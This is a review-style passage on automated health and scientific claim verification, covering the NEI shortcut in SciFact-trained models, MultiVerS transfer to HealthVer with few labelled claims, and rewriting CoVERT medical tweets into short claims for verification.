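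| Trained on | Placeholder (2) | Predictable position (22) | Unrelated (182) | Cited paper (212) | Near miss (225) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 100 | 94.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictable position | 100 | 100 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 29.4 | 44.5 |
| Cited paper | 76.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 | 57.8 | 50.8 |
| Near miss | 72.5 | 65.2 | 67.6 | 56.1 | 67.5 |

The model trained on placeholders fell from a perfect score to zero on both kinds of related evidence. Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with five training runs each of DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT, and all 15 models fell from 100 to 0. The model trained on unrelated text failed in the same way, but less severely. It learned to recognise when the topics didn't match, much like Thorne and colleagues' model trained on random Wikipedia sentences.

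The top row suggests that the placeholder-trained model learned to associate short evidence, and not just the marker, with NEI. The supported and refuted examples averaged about 265 tokens of evidence, and the model recognised NEI when the evidence had 2 or 22 tokens but never when it had 180 or more. Another test by Qiu and colleagues fits this. They took single sentences, averaging 24 tokens, from the same documents as the real evidence, and human annotators confirmed that these did not settle the claim. The placeholder-trained DeBERTa answered NEI for 90% of them. RoBERTa did so for about half and SciBERT for none, so the models did not all learn the same rule.

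Evidence length would also help explain Kumar's result. HealthVer's passages average 38 words, about as long as the evidence sentences for SciFact's supported and refuted claims. A model that relies on evidence length would therefore probably label neutral HealthVer pairs as supported or refuted.

### Checking that the evidence is really insufficient

A passage that shares many words with a claim may actually support it, in which case a model would be right to answer "supported". To check for mislabelling, two annotators judged 250 of the near-miss and cited-paper examples and found that 89% were truly insufficient, 6% supported the claim and 5% refuted it. They agreed on whether an example was valid in 95% of cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.74). After removing examples that were off topic or shared a claim with the training data, Qiu and colleagues had 54 confirmed examples for testing.

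The placeholder-trained DeBERTa recognised none of the 54. It labelled 87% of them as supported and 13% as refuted. BioLinkBERT divided HealthVer's neutral pairs in nearly the same way in Kumar's experiment (89% and 11%). The DeBERTa models trained on near misses and on cited papers recognised 69% and 68% respectively, and the one trained on unrelated text recognised 22%. With only 54 examples, differences of a few points mean little, but the difference between 0% and 69% is far too large to be chance.

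Qiu and colleagues describe the placeholder-trained model's errors as highly confident. Its average probabilities on the 54 examples were 0.54 for supported, 0.45 for refuted and 0.013 for NEI, so on average it gave NEI almost no probability but only slightly favored supported over refuted.

Adjusting the output would not repair such a model. NEI makes up 24% of Kumar's SciFact training data and 40% of HealthVer's test set, so the rescaling formula for label shift would multiply the NEI probability by about 1.65, raising 0.013 to 0.02. Wright and colleagues recovered most of the performance a FEVER-trained model lost on SciFact by changing its threshold for answering NEI, but that works only if the model gives inconclusive evidence a higher NEI probability than conclusive evidence. When all the inconclusive examples get a probability near 0.013, a threshold probably cannot separate them well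 from the conclusive ones.

The encoders in this study also did poorly on the two labels other than NEI. The placeholder-trained DeBERTa had a macro-F1 of 68.4 on its own version of the test, but its NEI score was 100, so its F1 on the other two labels averaged only 53. Random guessing between them would give about 49. The model trained on cited papers averaged only 29 on those labels on its own test. Its overall macro-F1 there was 38.6, lower than the 41.5 of the model trained on unrelated text, although it was much better at recognising NEI. Training on harder NEI examples therefore made the models better at recognising NEI, but did not always make them better at verification overall.

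### A language model that loses an ability

Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model that could already do the task fairly well from instructions alone. They fine-tuned it on 831 examples, changing only the NEI evidence between versions, and repeated each version five times. In the table, "related evidence" is the average NEI score on the near-miss and cited-paper tests. The recall column covers the 54 confirmed examples.

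| NEI evidence in fine-tuning | NEI F1, placeholders | NEI F1, related evidence | Recall, confirmed examples (%) | F1, refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 84.7 | 79.3 | 96.3 | 53.2 |
| Placeholders only | 100 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 64.5 |
| Near misses and cited papers | 92.0 | 83.4 | 90.0 | 78.4 |
| All five kinds | 95.5 | 81.7 | 85.6 | 79.5 |

Before fine-tuning, the model recognised nearly all the confirmed NEI examples, partly because it answered NEI too often (45% of the time, when the true share was 35%). Fine-tuning on placeholders almost eliminated its ability to recognise them, though it improved the model's score on refuted claims. Fine-tuning on related evidence preserved most of that ability and improved the score on refuted claims much more.

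This experiment is stronger than the encoder one because the model could tell all three labels apart. It also suggests that Kumar's results may have arisen because fine-tuning on blanks removed an ability that Mistral-7B and the others already had. Kumar does not report how those models scored on HealthVer before fine-tuning.

The finding may not extend to all language models. Qiu and colleagues planned to include Llama-3.1-8B but dropped it before fine-tuning because its answers changed too much with the order of the labels.

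### FEVER and multi-step claims

To see whether the effect exists outside SciFact, Qiu and colleagues ran smaller tests on FEVER and HoVer, a Wikipedia dataset whose claims need facts from several articles. On FEVER, they trained simple classifiers based on word counts. The one trained on placeholders scored 100 on placeholders and 0 on both near misses and unrelated text. But a classifier trained on near misses scored only 37 on them, so these classifiers were too weak to show what a neural network learns from FEVER.

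The NEI examples for HoVer were made by removing one of the facts needed to check a claim. A model trained on placeholders again went from an NEI score of 100 on placeholders to 0 on this test set of 7,978 examples. With a necessary fact missing, it gave "supported" a probability of 0.98 for the claim that Brett Herron's team competes in the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup. Training on examples with missing facts raised the NEI score on this test to 83.5, and that model also scored 97.3 on placeholders.

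Nobody checked by hand that the altered FEVER and HoVer examples had insufficient evidence. The HoVer result is still relevant to health claims, because the evidence for a claim with several facts often covers only some of them. HealthVer's annotators would label some of those pairs as supported, so a model trained on examples with missing facts would disagree with the annotators for a different reason.

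### Mixing and reporting

Mixing several kinds of NEI evidence in training was the most effective remedy that Qiu and colleagues tested. A DeBERTa model trained on all five kinds scored about 80 on both related-evidence tests and recognised 92% of the confirmed examples. Training on only the near-miss and cited-paper kinds gave scores of about 66 and 77% recognition, and training on the three easy kinds gave 18% recognition. The full mixture may have done better because it was larger, since the encoder mixtures combined whole training sets. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers kept the mixtures the same size, and the full mixture did no better on related evidence than the near-miss and cited-paper kinds alone.

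Even the best mixture scored about 10 points lower on related evidence than on easy evidence. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers:

- state how they built each NEI example;
- check whether features such as length or word overlap give the label away;
- have people confirm that the hard examples are truly insufficient;
- report a separate score for each kind of NEI evidence, including the worst;
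- report how often a model wrongly accepts or rejects a claim on insufficient evidence;
- describe the training data along with the model, because fine-tuning can create the weakness.

They also recommend that every benchmark include at least one easy kind of NEI, as a control, and one kind of human-checked related evidence. The choice of related evidence should depend on what the search system returns when it fails.

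The shortcut can lower transfer scores only where the test data contain inconclusive evidence. Such evidence is common in HealthVer, rare in PubHealth and absent from COVID-Fact, so the shortcut explains little or none of the loss on PubHealth and COVID-Fact.

It is unclear how much of the original HealthVer result the shortcut explains. Sarrouti and colleagues' SciFact-trained model scored 37 points below their HealthVer-trained one, but they do not describe what the SciFact-trained model was given as evidence for the NOINFO claims. If the evidence field was blank, as in Kumar's experiment, the shortcut probably explains a large part of the gap. If it contained sentences from the cited abstracts, as in Wadden and colleagues' work, most of the gap must have other causes.

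## MultiVerS: what a few labelled examples repair

Kumar's SciFact-trained models rarely answered NEI when HealthVer's evidence was inconclusive. A model trained on FEVER can make the opposite mistake and answer NEI to nearly everything. Wadden and colleagues found this with MultiVerS, which they designed to learn a new field from little labelled data. They also found that training it on 45 labelled HealthVer claims corrected much of the problem.

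### Reading the whole abstract

The leading earlier systems for scientific claims first select sentences that look like evidence, then label the claim based on them. One of these systems, VerT5erini, labels the claim using only the selected sentences, which can lose their meaning out of context. For example, one HealthVer claim is that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms. The deciding sentence in the abstract reports no evidence against using ibuprofen, but only another sentence makes clear that the question is about COVID-19.

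MultiVerS reads the claim, the paper's title and the whole abstract as one sequence, with a marker after each sentence. Its encoder is Longformer, which can process long texts. More than a quarter of SciFact's claim-abstract pairs exceed the 512 tokens that BERT and RoBERTa can read. The vector at the start of the sequence gives the label, and the vector at each sentence marker gives the probability that the sentence is evidence. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks:

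$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{evidence}}$$

Wadden and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15. The trained model predicts the label first, so a poor choice of evidence sentences can't change it. If the label is NEI, the model returns no evidence sentences. Otherwise it returns every sentence with a probability above 0.5, or the highest-scoring sentence if none qualifies.

Setting $\lambda$ to zero lets the model learn from examples that have a label but no marked sentences. These examples take much less work to produce because simple rules can label them.

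### Biomedical claims labelled by rule

Before training on a health dataset, MultiVerS trains on claims from other datasets, which Wadden and colleagues call pretraining. This stage uses 130,644 claims from FEVER and can also include two biomedical collections.

PubMedQA contains research abstracts whose titles state a finding, such as "Vitamin B6 supplementation increases immune responses in critically ill patients." The researchers used 58,370 of these titles as claims and treated each abstract as support for its title. They made refuted claims by removing the negation from titles with phrases like "does not", so that "smoking does not cause cancer" became "smoking causes cancer". These refuted claims contain no "not", so they can't reinforce the link between "not" and refutation that models learn from FEVER's negated claims.

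The other collection, Evidence Inference, records whether a treatment in a clinical trial raised or lowered an outcome compared with an alternative. Templates turned 7,395 of these records into claims, such as "Treatment with metronidazole decreases pre-term birth relative to placebo". Swapping "decreases" for "increases" turns this into a refuted claim.

The researchers also paired each claim with four abstracts that contained no evidence about it during pretraining, because this made the model's verdicts more precise. So at least four in five pretraining pairs were NEI.

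### Five verdicts on 903 pairs

MultiVerS rebuilt HealthVer so that each claim came with a full abstract. It matched the annotators' passages to papers in CORD-19, discarding passages it couldn't match and claims that the same abstract both supported and refuted. The resulting test set has 374 supported, 225 refuted and 304 NEI pairs.

Their F1 counts only verdicts, meaning answers of "supported" or "refuted", and is not macro-F1. Precision is the share of the model's verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of the 599 supported and refuted pairs that receive the correct verdict. A correct NEI answer does not directly raise F1, but any verdict on an NEI pair lowers precision.

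After pretraining on FEVER alone, with no HealthVer examples, MultiVerS had a precision of 80.0, a recall of 0.7 and an F1 of 1.3. Those percentages and the label counts imply that it gave five verdicts, four of them correct, and answered NEI to the other 898 pairs. Its macro-F1 would be about 18, because macro-F1 also gives credit for correct NEI answers. The 1.3 therefore isn't comparable with the 36.26 that Sarrouti and colleagues' FEVER-trained BERT scored.

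A precision based on five verdicts means little, but the FEVER-only model also gave few verdicts on the other datasets. On COVID-Fact, it gave 48 verdicts on 317 pairs and got 46 right. On SciFact, it gave 37 and got 31 right. It could evidently tell support from contradiction when it gave a verdict. Some of its NEI answers on COVID-Fact were also justified, since many of that dataset's machine-made false claims don't contradict their evidence.

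Adding the biomedical claims to the pretraining raised F1 on HealthVer to 30.7. The model gave 203 verdicts, 123 of them correct. On COVID-Fact it gave 297 and got 145 right, no better than guessing at random between the two labels. With the extra data, the model gave verdicts much more often, but they were somewhat less accurate.

### Training on 45 claims

Wadden and colleagues then trained each model further on 45 claims from the target dataset. For HealthVer, which averages nearly four abstracts per claim, that is about 170 labelled claim-abstract pairs. The table gives the HealthVer results. The verdict counts and the last row are calculated from the published percentages and label counts.

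| Pretraining | HealthVer training claims | Verdicts given | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0 | 5 | 4 | 80.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| FEVER and biomedical | 0 | 203 | 123 | 60.6 | 20.5 | 30.7 |
| None | 45 | 628 | 242 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 39.4 |
| FEVER | 45 | 539 | 304 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 53.4 |
| FEVER and biomedical | 45 | 451 | 287 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 54.7 |
| None | 1,622 | 591 | 443 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 74.5 |
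| FEVER | 1,622 | 592 | 459 | 77.5 | 76.6 | 77.1 |
| FEVER and biomedical | 1,622 | 579 | 457 | 78.9 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| Always answer "supported" | | 903 | 374 | 41.4 | 62.4 | 49.8 |

After training on 45 claims, the FEVER-only model gained 52 points and nearly matched the model that had also seen 65,765 biomedical claims. A model trained on the same 45 claims without pretraining scored 39.4. Wadden and colleagues conclude that a handful of target examples can "recalibrate" a model already trained to verify claims on another subject, but can't teach the task to a model without that training.

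The jump from 1.3 to 53.4 is less impressive given the last row, which shows that a model that always answered "supported" would score 49.8. It scores this high because this F1 rewards giving verdicts. Precision is a better sign of skill. After seeing the 45 claims, the FEVER-only model was right in 56% of its verdicts, compared with 41% for the constant answer. The model without pretraining was right in only 38.5%, which is below the constant answer, so it seems to have learned nothing useful.

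The COVID-Fact results show even more clearly that a model can't learn the task from 45 claims alone. Without pretraining, the model's precision, recall and F1 were all 67.8, the same as if it had answered "refuted" every time. The model pretrained only on FEVER scored 74.4 and the one with biomedical pretraining scored 69.7, so the biomedical data did not help.

SciFact is a better test because the model must judge ten retrieved abstracts per claim, most of them irrelevant, so a constant answer would score close to zero. After training on 45 SciFact claims, the model without pretraining scored 24.2, the model pretrained only on FEVER scored 54.5, and the model with both kinds of pretraining scored 63.3. A model trained on all 1,109 SciFact claims without pretraining also scored 63.3.

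All these scores come from single training runs, and a different choice of 45 claims might change them by several points. But ParagraphJoint, an earlier system that the researchers pretrained on the same data, showed the same pattern. Its score on HealthVer rose from 24.0 to 50.0 with 45 claims and to 71.5 with full training.

A result from Pan and colleagues also suggests that the first stage of training only needs to teach the basics of the task. Their model trained on all of FEVER did better on SciFact than one trained on a small sample of FEVER. But after both were trained on 150 SciFact examples, the small-sample model scored slightly higher (77.4 against 76.4).

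Full training on the target dataset still works better where enough labels exist. *SciClaims* (2025) reports that MultiVerS, trained on each target dataset, beat a language model given only instructions on FEVER, Climate-FEVER and SciFact, though by smaller margins on the last two. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, fine-tuned encoders beat a simple word-count classifier on all four test datasets, while systems tested on datasets they were not trained on failed on climate and social-media claims.

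### Label shift, concept shift or both?

"Recalibrate" suggests that the model could already interpret the evidence and only needed a different threshold for giving a verdict. Label shift would produce that situation, and at least 80% of the pretraining pairs were NEI, compared with 34% of HealthVer's test pairs. The rescaling formula for label shift would lower an NEI probability of 0.85 to about 0.42, leaving 0.58 for a verdict, so many hesitant NEI answers would change. Confident ones would not, because an NEI probability of 0.99 would fall only to 0.93.

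Two other results in the MultiVerS paper suggest that the label mix was not the whole cause. The researchers tested its effect on SciFact by adding 20 no-evidence abstracts per claim to the training data. When they supplied the right abstracts at test time, precision rose from 81.9 to 85.2 and recall fell from 85.6 to 75.2. The extra abstracts made the model more cautious, but this ten-point drop in recall is much smaller than the fall to 0.7%. The model with biomedical pretraining was also trained on four no-evidence abstracts per claim, yet it gave 40 times as many verdicts on HealthVer as the FEVER-only model.

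The label mix and unfamiliar inputs probably worked together. A change in the label mix hurts a model's accuracy most where the model is unsure, and research abstracts probably made the FEVER-only model unsure. Vocabulary is unlikely to be the reason, because the researchers started from a version of Longformer already trained on a large collection of scientific papers. FEVER doesn't give a model practice in matching a claim to a reported result, since its evidence sentences often state a fact in nearly the same words as the claim. PubMedQA's titles and abstracts do, which would explain why they helped before the model had seen any HealthVer claims.

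When the model with biomedical pretraining trained on 45 HealthVer claims, its recall more than doubled and its precision rose slightly, from 60.6 to 63.6. On SciFact, precision rose from 49.0 to 76.4 and recall from 44.6 to 54.1. Lowering the threshold for giving a verdict normally reduces precision, because it adds less certain ones, so the model must have become better at ranking pairs as well as giving more verdicts.

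Concept shift could look much like excessive caution, because HealthVer's rule on partial support counts as errors some of the NEI answers that FEVER's strict standard requires. A lower threshold would correct some of those answers by accident, but it could not teach the model the rule, which depends on distinguishing an abstract that confirms half of a claim from one that only discusses the same subject. Sarrouti and colleagues' manual check implies that at least about 15% of HealthVer's claims state several facts. At 15%, a sample of 45 would include around seven such claims.

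That would fit the 24-point gap that remains between the FEVER-only model given 45 claims and the one with full training. Wadden and colleagues note that the remaining gap is generally within ten points on COVID-Fact and SciFact but about 20 on HealthVer, and suggest that HealthVer's complex claims may be responsible. The comparison with COVID-Fact supports this only weakly, because always giving the same answer already scores so well there. HealthVer's full training set also covers the test set's questions and much of its evidence, so some of the 24 points probably come from familiarity with the material rather than from learning the labelling rule.

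Both label shift and concept shift are therefore probably present, with label shift contributing mainly to the collapse and concept shift mainly to the loss that remains after training on 45 labelled claims. Adjusting only the threshold for NEI would test this. Wright and colleagues recovered most of a FEVER-trained model's loss on SciFact that way, but Wadden and colleagues did not try it on HealthVer.

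### Transfer with the NEI pairs removed

In an appendix experiment, Wadden and colleagues trained MultiVerS on each of the three health datasets and tested it on the other two. COVID-Fact has no NEI label, so they removed the NEI pairs from the other two test sets and supplied the abstracts directly. The table gives F1 for verdicts and, separately, for finding and correctly labelling the evidence sentences.

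| Trained on | HealthVer verdicts | HealthVer sentences | COVID-Fact verdicts | COVID-Fact sentences | SciFact verdicts | SciFact sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer | 86.1 | 74.2 | 50.2 | 28.0 | 73.4 | 39.7 |
| COVID-Fact | 50.6 | 14.6 | 74.1 | 40.6 | 76.1 | 41.6 |
| SciFact | 70.5 | 20.5 | 54.6 | 33.9 | 89.2 | 72.1 |
| All three | 83.0 | 71.4 | 64.3 | 39.8 | 87.8 | 70.5 |

Models trained on SciFact or HealthVer scored about 16 points lower when predicting verdicts on the other dataset. Random guessing between two labels would score about 50, so each transferred model kept a little under 60% of the in-domain margin over guessing. Most of the ability to tell support from refutation therefore carried over, even though SciFact's claims were written for the dataset and HealthVer's were taken from existing text.

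Sarrouti and colleagues measured a 37-point gap from SciFact to HealthVer with all three labels. Subtracting the 16-point MultiVerS gap from it doesn't show how much NEI contributes, because the two figures aren't comparable. Theirs is a macro-F1 for BERT-base on selected passages, while the MultiVerS figure is a different F1 for a larger model reading whole abstracts. If the MultiVerS models in this test went through the usual pretraining, they had also been trained on almost 200,000 other claims before SciFact or HealthVer.

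Transfer to COVID-Fact was close to guessing, at 50.2 and 54.6. The test used only COVID-Fact evidence from research papers, not news articles. The source types therefore differed less than in Saakyan and colleagues' original experiment, but transfer was still poor. Results from the model trained on all three datasets suggest that the labels are the cause. Compared with the in-domain models, that model lost only 3 points on HealthVer and 1 on SciFact, but 10 on COVID-Fact. Evidently, one model can satisfy both HealthVer's and SciFact's labels for support and refutation, but COVID-Fact's labels fit less well with the other two.

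### Why evidence sentences transfer badly

Choosing evidence sentences transferred much worse than choosing the verdict. The SciFact-trained model scored 20.5 at choosing HealthVer's evidence sentences, 54 points below the in-domain model. Part of this gap is probably because the datasets define evidence differently. SciFact's annotators marked the smallest sets of sentences that justified a label. For HealthVer, the researchers marked every abstract sentence that overlapped by more than half with the passage an annotator had copied.

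People also disagree about which sentences count as evidence. When two annotators independently labelled 151 SciFact pairs, their agreement, measured as F1, was 89.1 for verdicts but only 67.4 for sentences. MultiVerS scored 75.0 on sentences against the SciFact labels, which suggests that it had learned to follow that dataset's conventions more closely than a second expert would.

Those conventions affect the verdicts of a system that must choose sentences before it chooses a label. Wadden and colleagues built a two-step version of their model that works this way and gave it the same FEVER and biomedical pretraining. Without HealthVer examples, it scored 3.2 on HealthVer, while the version that reads the whole abstract scored 30.7. After training on 45 HealthVer claims, the two-step version scored 52.8 and the other 54.7, and with full training the two-step version was slightly ahead.

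Training on selected sentences can also make a model worse at recognizing insufficient evidence. An annotator judged 128 SciFact examples and found that in 46 the marked sentences justified the label only when read with the rest of the abstract. One claim concerns errors in giving intravenous drugs, but its marked sentence mentions only "errors" with bolus (single large) doses. The two-step model gave the right verdict on 61% of these 46 examples. A model trained on whole abstracts but shown only selected sentences at test time was right on 13%, because it frequently answered NEI. Wadden and colleagues judged those NEI answers correct for the text the model was given, and concluded that the two-step model had learned to give verdicts on insufficient evidence.

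The MultiVerS paper suggests that choosing between "supported" and "refuted" may be nearly solved when each claim states a single fact and about 1,000 labelled claims from the field are available. HealthVer has enough labelled claims, but many of them state more than one fact.

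## Medical tweets rewritten as short claims

Tweets differ even more from SciFact's single-fact claims than HealthVer's search results do. *Entity-based Claim Representation Improves Fact-Checking of Medical Content in Tweets* (Wührl and Klinger, 2022) compares a SciFact claim, "Side effects associated with antidepressants increases risk of stroke", with a tweet whose author warns that antidepressants can lead to serotonin syndrome, says the condition nearly killed them in 2010, and mentions symptoms of stroke and seizure. Wührl and Klinger cut such tweets down to short claims and gave them to the MultiVerS models without retraining. They kept the evidence the same, so any change in score comes from the claim.

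### The CoVERT tweets

*CoVERT* (Mohr, Wührl and Klinger, 2022) contains 300 tweets about COVID-19 from January 2020 to June 2021. Each tweet includes a form of the word "cause" and a term such as "vaccine" or "symptom". Vladika and Matthes list six scientific fact-checking datasets and describe CoVERT as the only one with completely organic claims.

Three crowd workers with a background in biology or medicine checked each tweet. They searched Google and recorded a verdict, the passage that justified it and the page's web address, or chose NEI if they found nothing within two minutes. The majority verdicts were 198 supported, 66 refuted and 36 NEI.

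CoVERT's workers had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.44, well below HealthVer's 0.76. But HealthVer's annotators judged the same passage, while CoVERT's workers each searched for their own evidence, and two or more cited the same page for only 78 tweets. The workers disagreed most often over whether a claim was supported or NEI, which could simply mean that one of them had searched more successfully.

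Mohr and colleagues tested a FEVER-trained classifier on these tweets and their evidence, and it scored an F1 of 46. Further training on CoVERT raised the score to 69. Before that training, the model often predicted "not enough information", apparently because of the longer web passages. Part of the gain may come from learning the most common label, because the retrained model predicted "supported" 55 times instead of 33, and 15 of those predictions were wrong.

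### From tweet to short claim

CoVERT's annotators had also marked the medical entities in each tweet, such as diseases and treatments, and the causal relation between two of them. Wührl and Klinger assumed that these hold the core of a medical claim, and used them to build two kinds of short claim:

- **Triple:** the first entity, the name of the relation and the second entity, joined together.
- **Extract:** the tweet's own words from the start of one entity to the end of the other.

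One tweet asks readers if they know "that the vaccines could cause miscarriage", then discusses COVID-19 deaths among healthy people under 60 and asks about cancer. The entities are "vaccines" and "miscarriage", so the triple would be "vaccines cause of miscarriage". The extract is "vaccines could cause miscarriage". The evidence passage says that people have reported miscarriages after vaccination, but no more than one would ordinarily expect. The MultiVerS model trained on HealthVer answered "supported" when given the whole tweet, but correctly answered "refuted" when given the extract.

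Wührl and Klinger dropped the 36 NEI tweets, leaving 264, and gave the models one passage per tweet that agreed with the majority verdict. The table shows F1 for verdicts, as in the MultiVerS experiments. The claim-finder column is for a model that was trained to pick out claims in health news and had no access to the marked entities. The last row is calculated from the label counts.

| MultiVerS model trained on | Full tweet | Claim finder | Triple | Extract |
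|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.0 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| FEVER and biomedical | 8.0 | 18.3 | 32.8 | 26.4 |
| SciFact | 0.8 | 5.3 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| COVID-Fact | 7.9 | 21.7 | 41.3 | 37.6 |
| HealthVer | 45.2 | 48.2 | 54.7 | 62.0 |
| Average | 12.4 | 19.2 | 29.7 | 28.7 |
| Always answer "supported" | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

Triples and extracts did about equally well on average. Triples worked best for three models, and extracts for the other two, including the strongest.

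Most of the gain came from models answering NEI less often. The published percentages imply that the HealthVer-trained model gave 99 verdicts on full tweets, 82 of them correct, and 149 on extracts, 128 of them correct. That is 46 more correct verdicts out of 50 more given, much better than guessing. Still, no model scored as high as always answering "supported" would, because three quarters of the tweets are supported and NEI is never correct in this test.

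*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* also reports that systems developed for encyclopaedic claims often answered "not enough information" (NEI) when social media posts about climate change paraphrased scientific findings informally.

### How much of the loss comes from the claim's form

Wührl and Klinger had no MultiVerS model trained on tweets, so their results give a source drop instead of a transfer gap. The closest reference scores come from Wadden and colleagues, who tested each model on its own dataset, with the evidence supplied and no NEI pairs.

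| Training data | Own dataset | Full tweet | Best rewrite | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer | 86.1 | 45.2 | 62.0 | 41% |
| COVID-Fact | 74.1 | 7.9 | 41.3 | 50% |
| SciFact | 89.2 | 0.8 | 14.0 | 15% |

By this rough measure, the form of the claim accounts for between a seventh and a half of the loss. This estimate may be too high because the human annotations also told the method which of a tweet's claims to check, or too low because the rewritten claims were still awkward, such as "masks causes bacterial pneumonia".

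The HealthVer-trained model still got 136 of the 264 tweets wrong after they were rewritten, and for 90 of these it answered NEI both times. Some of those NEI answers are reasonable. One tweet claims that the mRNA in vaccines has no long-term effects because it decomposes within hours. The evidence states that mRNA breaks down within hours and never enters the cell nucleus, but doesn't mention long-term effects. CoVERT labels the tweet supported, while FEVER's strict standard would probably require NEI. Some of the remaining errors therefore come from differences in labelling and evidence, which rewording the claim can't fix.

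In *Self-Adaptive Paraphrasing and Preference Learning for Improved Claim Verifiability*, Wührl and Klinger (2024) ran a cleaner test by having the language model Llama-3-8B rewrite HealthVer's claims as tweets by invented people, such as a teenager or a truck driver. The verifier was a general language inference model with no fact-checking training. Its weighted F1, which counts each label in proportion to its frequency, was 46 on the original claims and 34 on the tweets. The evidence and labels were the same, so the 12-point drop came from the change in form.

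Asking Llama to extract the core claim from each tweet restored 9 of the 12 points. Wührl and Klinger also trained Llama over several rounds to prefer wordings that the verifier labelled correctly, but the score was no better, at 43.

Even on the original claims, the verifier scored far below the 73.5 that Sarrouti and colleagues got from BERT trained on HealthVer. The two scores come from different models and were averaged differently, but the comparison suggests that the tweet form accounts for about 12 of the roughly 40 points between the verifier's score on tweets and the score of an in-domain model. Real tweets might lower the score more, because many of the tweets Llama wrote began with stock phrases such as "Just learned that".

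### Finding the entities automatically

The gains on CoVERT relied on people marking the entities. In *An Entity-based Claim Extraction Pipeline for Real-world Biomedical Fact-checking*, Wührl, Grimminger and Klinger (2023) replaced the human annotators with a trained entity recogniser. The recogniser marked every medical term it found in a tweet, and the system extracted the text between each pair of terms. A classifier then chose the extract most likely to be the main claim.

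When an automatic recogniser replaced human annotations for finding entities, the average gain over full tweets fell from 16.3 points to 3.8. The COVID-Fact-trained model still improved on its full-tweet score, from 7.9 to 23.0, but the HealthVer-trained one dropped from 45.2 to 41.9. The recogniser's F1 for finding entities in CoVERT was only 38, and the system sometimes chose the wrong claim. In one tweet it picked "vaccines cause infertility & autism" where the human annotations gave "5G causes covid". The evidence was about the 5G claim, so "not enough information" (NEI) became a sensible answer.

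The same paper tested whether replacing lay terms with standard medical names would help. The replacement turned "medicines causes blood clots" into "pharmaceutical preparations causes thrombus". Average scores on triples fell from 29.7 to 22.6. But the software often chose the wrong name, and in one claim it replaced "COVID" with "Covi Anxiety Scale Clinical Classification". The drop therefore doesn't show that vocabulary is unimportant.

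### What a rewrite can lose

Shortening a tweet can change its claim. One CoVERT tweet says that the spike protein in the vaccine "may be toxic" to the cells lining blood vessels and is "likely the cause" of clotting problems. The triple, "S1 spike protein cause of clotting problems", drops these hedges, presenting a possibility as a fact. The version extracted from the tweet's text keeps both hedges because they fall between the entities.

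Extracts leave out whatever comes before the first entity in a tweet. One tweet said there is "no evidence" that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility, but its extract was "COVID19 #vaccines cause #infertility". The HealthVer-trained model correctly labelled the full tweet supported. It labelled the extract refuted, which is correct for the extract but wrong for the tweet.

Training a rewriter to produce claims that a verifier labels correctly can encourage it to change what a tweet says. In the 2024 experiment, Llama turned the HealthVer claim that boiled garlic water cures COVID-19 into a tweet calling the idea misinformation. The rewriter at first kept the denial, but after one round of training it produced "Sipping on boiled garlic water is a magic cure for COVID-19". This matches the original claim, whose label the researchers used for scoring, but contradicts the tweet. Some of the 12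 points lost on tweets may therefore come from Llama changing a claim's meaning while writing the tweet.

Language models also tend to drop qualifications in other medical texts. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion were nearly five times higher in model-written summaries of medical articles than in human-written ones. *MedScore* (2025), a method for checking medical answers claim by claim, counts a lost condition or modifier as a separate type of error. Any system that rewrites posts should therefore show the reader the rewritten claim next to the verdict, in line with Wührl and Klinger's advice to be open about the input.

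### Splitting and normalising claims

Splitting a claim into single facts is another way to make it resemble SciFact's claims. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), using the language model Qwen3-14B on 163 complex claims from COVID-Fact. The model's macro-F1 was 73.7 on whole claims and 72.5 on split ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test because COVID-Fact has faulty labels. Each part also came with the same evidence as the whole claim, so splitting did not direct the model to the relevant sentence.

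Splitting Twitter rumours into parts raised macro-F1 from 56.4 to 62.7 when annotators had found evidence for each part and the model received each part's correct label. Without those labels, the model scored 54.9, lower than with no splitting. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when each part has its own evidence and a reliable label.

*Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) reports a 6-point F1 gain on the biomedical benchmark BioNLI-300, but it combined splitting claims with web search, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from splitting. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier work in which splitting helped weaker verifiers more than stronger ones, which suggests that it will help less as models improve.

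A system that splits claims must also combine the verdicts on the parts, and the correct way to do so depends on whether the dataset counts partial support as support, as HealthVer does. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth. It adds that even a split that preserves truth can lose what a reader would infer from the whole claim.

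*AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) defines claim normalisation as turning informal posts into concise, self-contained statements that someone could verify, while keeping all the factual content. *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025) describes a 2025 competition in 20 languages that scored systems with METEOR, which compares their wording with that of human-written claims. The competition did not measure whether normalised claims lead to more accurate verdicts.

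### Claims that nobody can check

Some claims can't be verified for lack of evidence, however well they are worded. Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, extracted 1,448 claims from 572 medical tweets and had two experienced annotators look for evidence in PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. The annotators found no evidence for 447 claims (31%), full or partial support for 62%, and evidence refuting about 7%.

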